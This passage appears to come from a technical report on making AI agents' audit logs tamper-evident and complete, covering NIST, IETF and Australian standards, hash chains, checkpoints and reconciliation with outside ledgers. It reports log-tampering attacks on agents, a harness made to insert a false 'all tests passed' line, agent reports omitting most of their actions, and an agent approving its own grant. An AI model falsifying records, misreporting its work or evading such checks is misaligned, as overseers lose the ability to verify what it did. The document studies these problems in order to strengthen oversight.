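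A resourceful assessor could do better by also testing AU-12, comparing a count of known actions with the log entries, as a notified body could under the AI Act. The definition of a test doesn't rule this out. However, SP 800-53A lets each organisation decide how extensive and rigorous its assessments should be, according to its executive summary, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*. The three depths are closer to assurance levels than anything in the AI Act, because they describe how hard the assessor looked for evidence. A buyer who learns only that the firm "passed AU-5" should also ask about the assessment's depth and coverage.

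### NIST's work on agents

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on a possible project to show how an organisation can identify its agents and control what they can access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, which would initially cover agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

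Two of the paper's questions concern logs. One is how to make agents log their "actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". The other is how to ensure non-repudiation for an agent's actions and tie them back to a human authorisation, which is the gap AU-10 leaves in the case of tx-23. The paper doesn't propose answers to either.

"Intent" is harder to verify than an action. An auditor can check a recorded action against another system, as the firm can check a sent email against its gateway. But the intent behind the email exists, if anywhere, in the model's workings and the text it produces. A log could preserve the model's explanation perfectly and still not show whether it was true.

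The paper also lists six standards that the project might use. They include OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to a service, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Most of the six concern identity and access, and none is for protecting logs, but Booth and colleagues invite suggestions for other standards. The project would eventually produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology. Comments closed on 2 April 2026, and the paper's catalogue entry lists it as an initial public draft.

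NIST's other project would adapt SP 800-53 itself through overlays, which are versions of the control catalogue for particular technologies or settings. As NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, an overlay's writers choose the relevant controls, change them where necessary, add guidance and fill in some of the blanks. NIST has proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. An agent overlay could, for example, add tool calls to the list of events for AU-2, or require records to include the arguments of each call under AU-3.

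NIST has not yet published either of the agent overlays. As of 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offers only an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications or sort CVs. The wording of the title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The project still covers the same ordinary systems. NIST hasn't changed documents it had already issued, so anyone searching for its guidance on agents has to try both terms.

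### The IETF draft on agent identity

An IETF draft goes further than NIST's questions and sets a minimum for what an agent's audit records contain, but a draft isn't a standard until the IETF approves and publishes it. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which represents only the people who wrote it. If a working group adopts the draft, the group takes responsibility for developing it. The file name of a working group's draft usually begins with "draft-ietf", while an individual draft's usually has an author's name or initials after "draft".

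*AI-Auth*, which the IETF posted in March 2026, began as an individual draft. It describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of the functions an organisation needs to identify its agents and control their access. The draft explains how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes the thinking behind it as a response to an "assembly gap" rather than a shortage of standards.

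In June the editors presented the draft to WIMSE, a working group on identity for software that runs across several systems. The minutes, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record broad support. One participant, Yaron Sheffer, wanted the group to adopt it but thought it felt "more like shopping list of standards" and found the relationship between two of its main components unclear. The chairs didn't call for adoption at that meeting, partly because the group had other documents to finish. It is now a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

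According to a separate individual draft in the IETF archive, the AIMS draft's minimum for an audit record before adoption included the agent's authenticated identifier, the person or system on whose behalf it acted, the resource or tool, and the requested action. AIMS also calls for tamper-evident audit records. It doesn't define a signed record of the authorization decision, according to the same individual draft, so organisations have to choose how to make one.

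The listed fields solve one of the problems with AU-3 by separating the agent from the user, but they don't include the arguments of the action. A minimal record of tx-19 could show that the document agent, acting for a particular lawyer, asked to send an email with the email tool, but it need not show who received the email or what was attached. The record could have had the same content if the agent had sent a different client's file to a journalist, and making it tamper-evident would not have revealed the difference. An auditor could not check such a record against P-7, which depends on the recipient and the attachment. The individual draft proposes to fill this gap with a record that the IETF archive describes as cryptographically committed to the exact bytes of the request.

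### Australia's standard for government agents

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added statements on agents to the technical standard that Australian government agencies use for AI. Under statement AGT.8, agencies must continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. Suggested measures include monitoring the sequence of an agent's actions, errors from failed tool calls, and misuse of tools. If an agent isn't permitted to delete emails or audit logs, the agency should closely monitor whether it complies.

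The statement's wording on audit trails is weaker. Agencies "should" set up a control tower, a central system for overseeing all their agents, and it "may" include audit trails and compliance reporting. An agency could therefore comply with AGT.8 by watching its agents on a live dashboard, without keeping a record that an investigator could use a month later. The main AI standard still applies alongside the new statements, so an agency would also need to check that standard's requirements for records.

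The table sets these sources beside the AI Act. "Levels" here means any grades the source defines, whether for controls, logs or assessments.

| Source | Legal force | What to record | Levels | Verification procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest | Events relevant to three purposes, with specific fields only for remote biometric identification | None for logs | None for logs |
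| NIST SP 800-53, AU family | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for most others | Event types the organisation selects, with six facts about each | Baselines that select controls | Provided in SP 800-53A |
| NIST SP 800-53A | Assessment guidance that organisations can tailor | Does not set log contents | Basic, focused and comprehensive depth and coverage | Examine, interview and test |
| Booth and colleagues | None, a request for comments | No list, but asks how to log actions and intent | None | None |
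| NIST overlays for agents | None, proposed only | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| IETF AIMS draft | None, a working-group draft | Agent, person or system represented, tool or resource, and action, among others | None in the audit minimum | No signed record of the authorization decision to check |
| Digital Transformation Agency, AGT.8 | Government standard for Australian agencies | Audit trails as an optional part of a recommended control tower | None | Ongoing testing and monitoring of agents, but no procedure for checking logs |

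## Proof that a log has not been altered

The firm in the running example keeps its agent log on its own servers, so an auditor who receives the March log in June has to consider whether somebody has changed it since. A log has integrity if its entries are still as the software wrote them.

A log has kept its integrity since a given time if the entries it contained then are still at its start, in the same order and with the same contents. New entries can follow them, but editing, deleting or swapping old entries, or inserting a new one among them, breaks integrity. An email that the harness never recorded doesn't break it, because there was no entry to change. This definition is narrower than the one in CEN's draft standard, which includes completeness.

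Agent logs are often easy to change. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-source agents, mostly in their recommended default settings. In the log-tampering attack, the attacker had no direct access to the machine and could only send the agent messages through a chat channel. The attack worked on three of the four agents within three attempts. According to Pirch and colleagues, most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite.

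### From append-only storage to an outside checkpoint

The simplest protection is append-only storage, in which the operating system lets programs add to the end of a file but not change or delete what is already there. Linux has a setting for this, but an administrator can turn it off, edit the file and turn it back on. The file will then look the same as one that nobody touched, so append-only storage doesn't give an auditor a way to detect the change.

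A hash chain does. It fingerprints log entries with a hash function, H, as the firm's systems already do with attachments. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes from data of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If m(i) is the i-th entry and h(i) is its hash, then:

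h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

The starting value h(0) is fixed in advance, for example as 32 zero bytes. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so h(5) depends on all five entries. A verifier recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored hashes.

The verifier must hash exactly the same bytes as the logger. Many logs use JSON, a text format in which the same entry can have its fields in different orders or its numbers written in different ways, and each variant has a different hash. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem by using an encoding with fixed rules for field order and number format.

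A digital signature adds evidence about who produced the log. The logger signs a hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A signature on h(5) covers the whole log up to that point. The signature shows that somebody with access to the key signed this version, but they could have signed another version too.

The last protection is a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, kept by another party. The firm could send one to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor couldn't learn anything about the clients' papers from the 32-byte hash, but the firm could no longer change an earlier entry without producing a hash that differs from the auditor's copy.

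### Tampering with a five-entry log

Suppose the document agent's log contains these five entries, which extend Zhao's invented example.

| Entry | Date | Recorded event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March | Read a document in the matter folder | h(1) = H(h(0), m(1)) |
| 2 | 4 March | Sent tx-19 with the approved attachment | h(2) = H(h(1), m(2)) |
| 3 | 6 March | Sent tx-23 with an attachment to a press address | h(3) = H(h(2), m(3)) |
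| 4 | 6 March | Summarised a document | h(4) = H(h(3), m(4)) |
| 5 | 6 March | Emailed the press address to ask it to delete the attachment | h(5) = H(h(4), m(5)) |

An employee who wants to hide tx-23 changes the recipient in entry 3 to a client's address. A verifier who recalculates h(3) gets a different value from the stored one and so detects the change. The verifier doesn't need a key for this.

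The employee might instead delete entry 5, which shows that somebody at the firm knew about the mistake on 6 March. The other four entries still form a valid chain, as they did before the agent sent its last email. If the harness signed each hash as it went along, the four remaining signatures are also valid. Only somebody who knows that a fifth entry existed can tell that it is missing.

A more careful employee changes entry 3 and then recalculates h(3), h(4) and h(5), which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent. If the harness had signed the original hashes, the employee would need the harness's key to sign the new ones. With that key, the employee could produce a false log that passed every check on the chain and the signatures, but its h(5) would still differ from the one the outside auditor received on the evening of 6 March.

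| Protection | Change entry 3 only | Delete entry 5 | Change entry 3 and recalculate the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Blocked, unless the storage administrator helps | Blocked, unless the storage administrator helps | Blocked, unless the storage administrator helps |
| Hash chain | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Hash chain with signatures | Exposed | Not exposed | Exposed only if the employee lacks the key |
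| Hash chain with h(5) held by an outsider | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same pattern when they tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. The 90% detection rate mostly reflects where they chose to tamper. Someone hiding an agent's latest action would always be changing the last entry, which the chain does not protect. They also made ten alternative histories, each with its own consistent chain. None could be detected from the log alone, but all ten failed to match the outside checkpoints.

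A key held by the firm protects the log against everyone except the firm. This is true even if the key is locked in a hardware module that never releases it, because the firm can use the module to sign a false version. Some designs openly accept this limit. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), the harness writes hash-chained records to a store that the agent can't modify. The paper states that the design doesn't cover a compromised harness, a compromised inference server (the computer that runs the model) or an operator who can rewrite the store. This is reasonable for a firm that wants to diagnose its own agent's failures, but a client in a dispute with the firm would want a checkpoint from outside the firm.

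### Who keeps the checkpoint, and how often

A checkpoint protects only entries that existed when the firm sent it. If the firm sends one at six every evening, it can rewrite that day's entries until six. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period but cost more if an outside service charges for each one.

The other party could be an auditor, a timestamping authority (a service that signs a hash together with the time it received it) or a public log that many organisations use. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their checkpoints on a public blockchain, which suits parties who have not agreed on whom to trust. They estimate that checkpoints for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected. Batches of ten reduce this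 to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. These estimates are rough because they combine usage measured on a test network with assumed fees.

The law firm probably doesn't need a blockchain. It could agree with its clients on an auditor and email the hash to that auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves expect a public log or a timestamping authority to be cheaper and simpler where such an agreement exists. Whoever receives the checkpoints must notice when one is late, since a firm could delay a checkpoint to gain time to edit its log. Somebody also has to keep the log itself, because a checkpoint can show that the log has changed but can't be used to reconstruct missing entries.

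### Short proofs from Merkle trees

With a hash chain, checking one old entry against a recent checkpoint is slow. To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of a million entries, the firm would have to show the verifier every later entry, including those about other clients.

A Merkle tree lets a verifier check one entry without reading the rest of the log. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root. In a log of eight entries, a verifier who has the root and entry 3 needs only three more hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The verifier uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for an entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640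 bytes with SHA-256. A client could check the entry for its own email without seeing anyone else's.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed a tree of this kind for logs that keep growing. They assume that the logger may be dishonest and that auditors regularly challenge it. The logger must prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with what the auditors saw before. The size of both proofs grows only logarithmically with the log's length. In benchmarks on 2009 hardware, their implementation recorded more than 1,750 events per second and answered more than 8,000 audits per second.

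These proofs are useful only if auditors ask for them and compare the roots they have received. Without that comparison, a dishonest firm could keep two logs, show one to its regulator and the other to its client, and give each valid proofs.

### Keys that change with every entry

Entries logged since the last checkpoint are unprotected if an intruder breaks into the machine before the next one. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects everything the machine logged before the break-in.

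In a simplified version of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine starts with a secret key, A(1), and a trusted party keeps a copy. The machine uses A(1) to calculate an authentication code for entry 1. It then hashes the key to get A(2) = H(A(1)), erases A(1), and uses A(2) for entry 2. It changes the key in this way after every entry. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only A(6). Nobody can run the hash function backwards to get A(3), so the intruder can't calculate a valid code for a false entry 3. The trusted party can calculate every key from A(1) and check the whole log. The full scheme also encrypts the entries, so that the intruder can't read the old ones.

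Entries written after the break-in are not protected, because the intruder has the current key and can write whatever they like. They may also be able to delete the latest entries and make it look as though logging stopped early, unless the trusted party knows how many entries to expect.

The method also depends on who holds A(1), because that party can forge any entry. If the firm's own IT department keeps it, the log is safe from intruders but not from the firm. If the auditor keeps it, a regulator has to trust the auditor. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that logs protected with shared secret keys can't be verified publicly, and that the existing public-key alternatives required heavy computation from both loggers and verifiers.

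### The Integrity Strength scale

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of agent logs on a four-step scale that they call Integrity Strength:

- **Level 0, none:** somebody could change entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry is linked to the one before it, so changing one breaks the links that follow.
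- **Level 3, signed:** entries or batches of entries have digital signatures, so a third party can verify them without relying on the original system.

An auditor could usually work out a log's level in a few minutes. But the scale ranks mechanisms, and how well a mechanism protects a log depends on who controls it. The table shows whether the scale's order holds for five arrangements that the document agent's firm might choose.

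| Arrangement | Level | Could the firm alter last week's entries without detection? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness chains and signs its log, and the firm holds the key and the only copy | 3 | Yes, by rewriting and signing again |
| The harness signs each entry separately, with no chain or entry numbers | 3 | Yes, by deleting whole entries, even without the key |
| The firm signs an ordinary text file at the end of each month | 3 | Yes, until it signs the file |
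| The harness chains its log and sends an hourly checkpoint to a client | 2 | No, because the checkpoints would no longer match |
| An outside company runs an append-only store and receives each entry at once | 1 | No, unless the outside company helps |

For a client who suspects the firm, the ranking is almost reversed. The level 1 arrangement protects the client better than any of the three at level 3, because the firm doesn't control the log store. The separately signed entries are in one respect weaker than an unsigned chain, because deleting an entry from the middle of a chain leaves a broken link.

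Nian and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that signing a record late can raise its level but can't show that nobody changed it before it was signed. The scale doesn't account for when a record was signed, who owns the key or whether there is an outside checkpoint. Nian and colleagues rate their own tool, Aegis, at level 3 because it chains and signs its records, but they don't specify who would hold the key in a real deployment.

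The order makes more sense if the threat is an outsider who can edit files but can't reach the signing key, because a signed chain protects against that person better than a plain chain does. The scale would be more useful if each grade included the party it protects against and when that protection begins. Without those details, "level 3" describes the log's format and gives a client little reason to believe that the firm has not altered the entries.

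### What tamper evidence costs

Tamper evidence adds little delay, though the published figures measure different things. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and keeps signed, hash-chained records. Across 1,000 calls, the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of them and at most 23.1 for 99%. Signing accounts for only part of this delay, which also includes extracting the text of the call, sending it to the checking service and evaluating it against policy. By comparison, the model itself typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

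Bindschaedler and colleagues report a much smaller figure, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. They write that the full system "adds" this much, but their results table shows that it is the total for recording an event. Plain logging, without any protection, already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Of the extra space, 204 bytes come from a more detailed event format and only 36 from the chain, the tree and the checkpoints. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system was preparing a checkpoint for the blockchain. They took these measurements on one computer with artificial workloads, and a replay of 38 events from real programming agents showed a similar pattern.

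*Governed MCP* (2026) reports that each hash-chained record takes 0.73 microseconds in a system that checks tool calls inside the operating system's kernel. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) estimates that a signed record takes about 2 milliseconds and a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

Even the slowest of these would make little difference to an agent that sends 400 emails a month. At 512 bytes each, the records would take up about 200 kilobytes. The larger burden is organisational, since the firm has to manage keys, find somebody to hold the checkpoints and make sure that person checks them.

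### Three IETF drafts for agent records

The AIMS draft calls for tamper-evident audit records, and several individual drafts propose formats for them. Three of these drafts describe their formats in similar terms, but the protection they provide differs considerably.

Sharif's draft requires a SHA-256 hash chain but makes signatures optional. It defines five "trust levels", which grade how well others have verified an agent's identity. At the lower levels, an agent may write its own records. The draft recommends a separate recorder from the third level upwards, and a timestamp from an outside authority from the fourth. It also suggests keeping a second, append-only copy with somebody other than the agent's operator and comparing the two copies every hour or day. The binding rules therefore allow a firm to keep the only copy of an unsigned chain.

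To protect privacy, the draft has the log store a hash of each tool call's arguments instead of the arguments. An auditor checking tx-19 against policy P-7 would have to get the recipient and attachment from the firm, then hash them to confirm that they match the stored hash. The draft also lets a firm erase an entry, for example to comply with data protection law, by replacing it with a marker that contains the original's hash, and verifiers still accept the chain. An auditor can see that the firm erased something and the reason it gave, but the firm could use the same procedure to remove an embarrassing entry.

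The draft's claims about the AI Act need care because its compliance checklist applies the fields for remote biometric identification to every high-risk system, as BAUER GROUP's documentation does, and the draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) addresses the case where a firm holds its own signing key. SCITT is an IETF architecture for publicly verifiable statements about supply chains. In the agent version, the operator signs a record of each important action and sends it to an independent custodian. The custodian checks that the record follows the previous one, adds it to an append-only chain and returns a signed receipt. An auditor or insurer can later verify the records without the operator's cooperation.

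In the example, the firm could not change tx-23 after the custodian had accepted it. The firm could still change the record before submitting it, and the draft allows up to five minutes after capture for submission. According to the draft, the guarantees are void if one organisation is both operator and custodian, and an operator and custodian that collude can fabricate or suppress evidence.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs an agent's session into a single file that a recipient can check offline. The file contains the log, a public key, an optional signature and a small program that verifies the chain. The hash of each entry covers only seven fields: the entry number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. It leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs, so the employee could change the recipient of tx-23 from the press address to a client without breaking the chain. Any signature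 would also remain valid, because it covers only the hashes. The draft nevertheless lists changes to any field as detectable. Recipients should also use their own copy of the verifying program, because somebody who forged the log could have replaced the program too.

| Draft | Standing in December 2026 | Required protection | What it can prove, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail (Sharif) | Individual draft, valid until 19 February 2027 | Hash chain | Anyone with the log can detect edits, unless the editor recalculated the chain |
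| SCITT profile (Emirdag) | Individual draft, April version expired on 15 October 2026 | Hash chain, operator's signature and custodian's receipt | Anyone who trusts the custodian can detect changes the operator made after submission |
| AIVS (Stone) | Individual draft, March version expired in September 2026 | Hash chain over seven fields | The recipient can detect edits to those fields, unless the editor recalculated the chain |

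### What an unaltered log leaves open

All these methods start protecting an entry when the software writes it, or when it is later signed or checkpointed. They can't show that the entry was true. If the software recorded the wrong recipient, write-once storage or a hash chain would preserve the error, and the outside auditor would hold a valid checkpoint of it. In one test, 28 false records passed verification by a harness's own hash chain. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent its actions and still produce a valid chain, and Emirdag likewise limits the evidence to what the operator recorded.

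Hashes, signatures and checkpoints also can't show that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder can only protect the events that reach it. Entry numbers don't reveal unrecorded events, since the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry. If the harness had never recorded tx-23, it would have numbered the other four entries from one to four, and every hash, signature and checkpoint would have matched.

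## Proof that a log leaves nothing out

A log is complete for a given scope and period if it has an entry for every event in that scope during that period. The document agent's log would be complete for external emails in March if it had an entry for each email the agent sent outside the firm that month, even if it had none for the files the agent read. A log can have perfect integrity and still lack entries for half of the month's emails. A complete log can also become incomplete if somebody deletes an entry.

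ISA 315, an international standard for auditing company accounts, similarly separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event), as Zhao explains. An auditor can test occurrence by picking an entry in the books and looking for outside evidence of it, such as a delivery note. To test completeness, the auditor starts with outside evidence and looks for the matching entry in the books. An auditor who starts with the log can't find a missing email, because it has no entry there.

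### Coverage and fidelity

An entry can exist and still be almost useless, for example if it shows that the agent sent an email but not to whom. Nian and colleagues therefore use two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the record. Record fidelity is how much of the necessary detail the record holds about those actions:

coverage = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions

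fidelity = average, over the actions with an entry, of (needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields)

Suppose the agent sent five emails with attachments in one week, and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one: recipient, attachment hash, time, user and grant reference.

| Email | Fields in the agent log | Share of needed fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 1 |
| 2 | All five | 1 |
| 3 | All five | 1 |
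| 4 | Time and user only | 0.4 |
| 5 | No entry | Not counted |

Coverage is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, and fidelity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.4) ÷ 4, or 0.85. If the harness had not recorded email 4 at all, coverage would fall to 0.6 but fidelity would rise to 1, so a supplier that reported only fidelity could improve its score by recording less.

A more basic problem is that nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone. The log in the example contains four emails, so anyone calculating coverage would have to learn about the fifth from another source.

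An agent's own account of its work is no substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' closing reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. Summaries have to be shorter than logs, but the median report made only four claims, while the median session had 59 actions.

A single missing field can also prevent an audit. Suppose the harness records every email but never the recipient. Coverage is 1 and fidelity is 0.8, but nobody can use the log to check any email against policy P-7, which requires a grant that names the recipient. Nian and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy is undecidable from the record if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains. Combining entries can't supply a field that none of them contains, so more entries in the same format wouldn't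 help. The mail gateway's log would help, because it includes the recipient.

The proof is slightly too strict, since it treats every field as necessary for any verdict. If a complete grant log contained no grants for March, every email with an attachment would violate P-7, whoever received it. An auditor may therefore still be able to show a violation when a field is missing, even though the firm can't show that it complied.

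### From a statement to an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable if its policy version, scope, records (with their writers named) and decision rule are all fixed before anyone looks at the records, and if an auditor can obtain those records. "A person approves every external email" fails this test, so Zhao rewrites it as the claim that all of the agent's external emails with attachments in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. The records for this claim are the agent log, the grant log and the gateway log.

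The new claim is narrower than the original. It does not cover emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A client might well have expected more from the original statement.

The decision rule has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one of the emails violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
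- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records capture every email in scope, and each one complies.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

One email missing from the log is enough to contradict the claim that the agent log contains every external email, but supporting the claim requires evidence about all of them. For such claims, Zhao's rule is to compare the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, a process called reconciliation.

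### Two worlds with the same log

Zhao proves that a firm's own log can't support the claim that it leaves nothing out. In one scenario, an agent sends two emails in March, a and b, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a second scenario, it also sends email c without a grant and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both scenarios, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second scenario and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can only answer "undecidable".

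This doesn't depend on the details of the example. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with one extra email that violates the policy and appears in no record the auditor reads. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't reveal the extra email, because they cover only the entries the firm submitted, and those are the same in both histories. If the claim is that the log contains everything, any email missing from the log makes it false, whether or not the email violates a policy.

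A gateway log changes the result because it would contain c only in the second world. The auditor would still need a complete grant log to show that nobody had approved c.

### Testing the premises

The proof relies on a simplified model. In it, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the team that runs the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through their systems, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. If the authorization server records an approval under somebody's account, that person gave it.

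Harnesses can invent entries, as experiments described below show. Allowing for this only adds to the possible situations consistent with the firm's log, so an auditor who couldn't support the claim before still can't. It also weakens contradictions, because an entry in the agent log no longer proves that the agent sent the email. The auditor would need a gateway entry that identifies the sender.

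The accuracy of the independent writer matters more. A gateway can run out of disk space, and if it loses c, the auditor again cannot tell the two worlds apart. The auditor therefore needs some evidence that the gateway log is complete. The premise about approvals is also doubtful for agents that work in a user's own browser. An agent that could open the approval page while a lawyer was signed in could approve its own grant, and the authorization server would record the approval as hers.

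The proof also sets a stricter standard than auditors do, since they accept a small risk of error, work from samples and overlook trivial mistakes. Zhao leaves all of these practices aside. A review of the harness's code might be enough for an agent whose errors do little harm. But the log alone gives little basis for even a rough estimate of how much is missing, because it can look the same whether it omits half of the emails or none.

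### The verdicts in the email example

Zhao applies the three verdicts to four emails from the invented firm. The last column adds whether each email appears in the agent log.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict under P-7 | In the agent log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a user approved the grant first | Complies | Yes |
| tx-23 | The agent log has a confirmation in the chat window, the gateway has the delivery, and a complete grant log has no grant | Violates, so the March claim is contradicted | Yes |
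| tx-31 | The agent log names no grant, and the firm has lost the grant log for that hour | Undecidable | Yes |
| Fourth email | The gateway has a delivery from the agent's account, with no matching grant | Undecidable | No |

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the grant log being complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a grant. It doesn't show that the lawyer objected to the email, since she may have clicked "confirm" and meant it. Even if she did, P-7 requires a grant, and a confirmation recorded by the harness isn't one.

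The firm lost the grants for tx-31 when it moved its log to new storage. An auditor who reported a violation would be treating a gap in the records as a fact about what people did. Losing the records is itself a failing, and Zhao recommends reporting it separately from the verdict.

The agent log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it from the same account, in which case the agent log isn't missing anything. The firm could settle such cases in future by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

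Of all the emails, tx-23 is the strongest evidence against the claim about approvals, but it counts in favour of the claim about logging, because the harness recorded it. Even without tx-23, the March claim would be unsupported until somebody matched every delivery in the gateway log to a grant.

### What harnesses leave out in practice

Zhao's firm is fictional, but Dai and colleagues tested for the same problem in real software. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept nothing comparable.

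A language model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A second model, from another company, gave the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen and a slightly more favourable one on the last. People checked some of the study's other judgements but none of these. The study covers only frameworks with public source code, so closed products such as Claude Code may differ.

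Dai and colleagues then ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and compared their records with a separate ledger kept by the sandbox. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for one call, and saved neither the reply nor its refusal. It also refused calls with an argument it didn't recognise. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from SWE-agent's records, and the gaps affected 19 of its 28 runs. Each record looked orderly despite the gaps, and nobody had tampered with any of them.

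These records are incomplete if the claim is that every tool call is logged, but not if the claim is that every action is logged, because SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls. Someone investigating why a model kept trying a forbidden command would want to see those calls. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 unaltered records in the comparison would mislead a reader, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

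They also made a harness write false records on purpose. They gave aider, a programming agent, a hash chain over its own log. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence reporting that all the tests had passed. These were the 28 false records mentioned earlier that passed the hash chain's verification.

### How well readers detect altered records

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one passage in each copy. They revised their method until a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered version when shown it side by side with the original. Three language models and a panel of people then each judged records one at a time.

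| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records as altered. In an organisation where tampering is rare, most of its warnings would be false.

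Omissions were especially hard to detect. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether each aider record was a faithful account. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. Claude did little better, flagging 7 of 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. Both caught the invented sentence more often than the omissions, Claude every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14. That sentence reported a test run, but the record contained no output from it, so there was a contradiction to find. A better model might catch more contradictions, but an omission can be made without creating one, and then the two-worlds argument applies to any reader.

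### Reconciliation with an outside ledger

The sandbox is an example of a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same activity. Its ledger logged every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Two mechanical text comparisons then checked the harness's record against the ledger. Items found only in the ledger would be omissions, and items found only in the harness's record would be inventions or rewrites. Because the checks were mechanical, no reader had to decide what looked suspicious.

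Each record format needed a short rule for splitting the file into items and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds. The researchers could have tuned these rules until the results looked good, so the order in which they wrote them matters.

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 115 pairs of records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with exemptions named in advance, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
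| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

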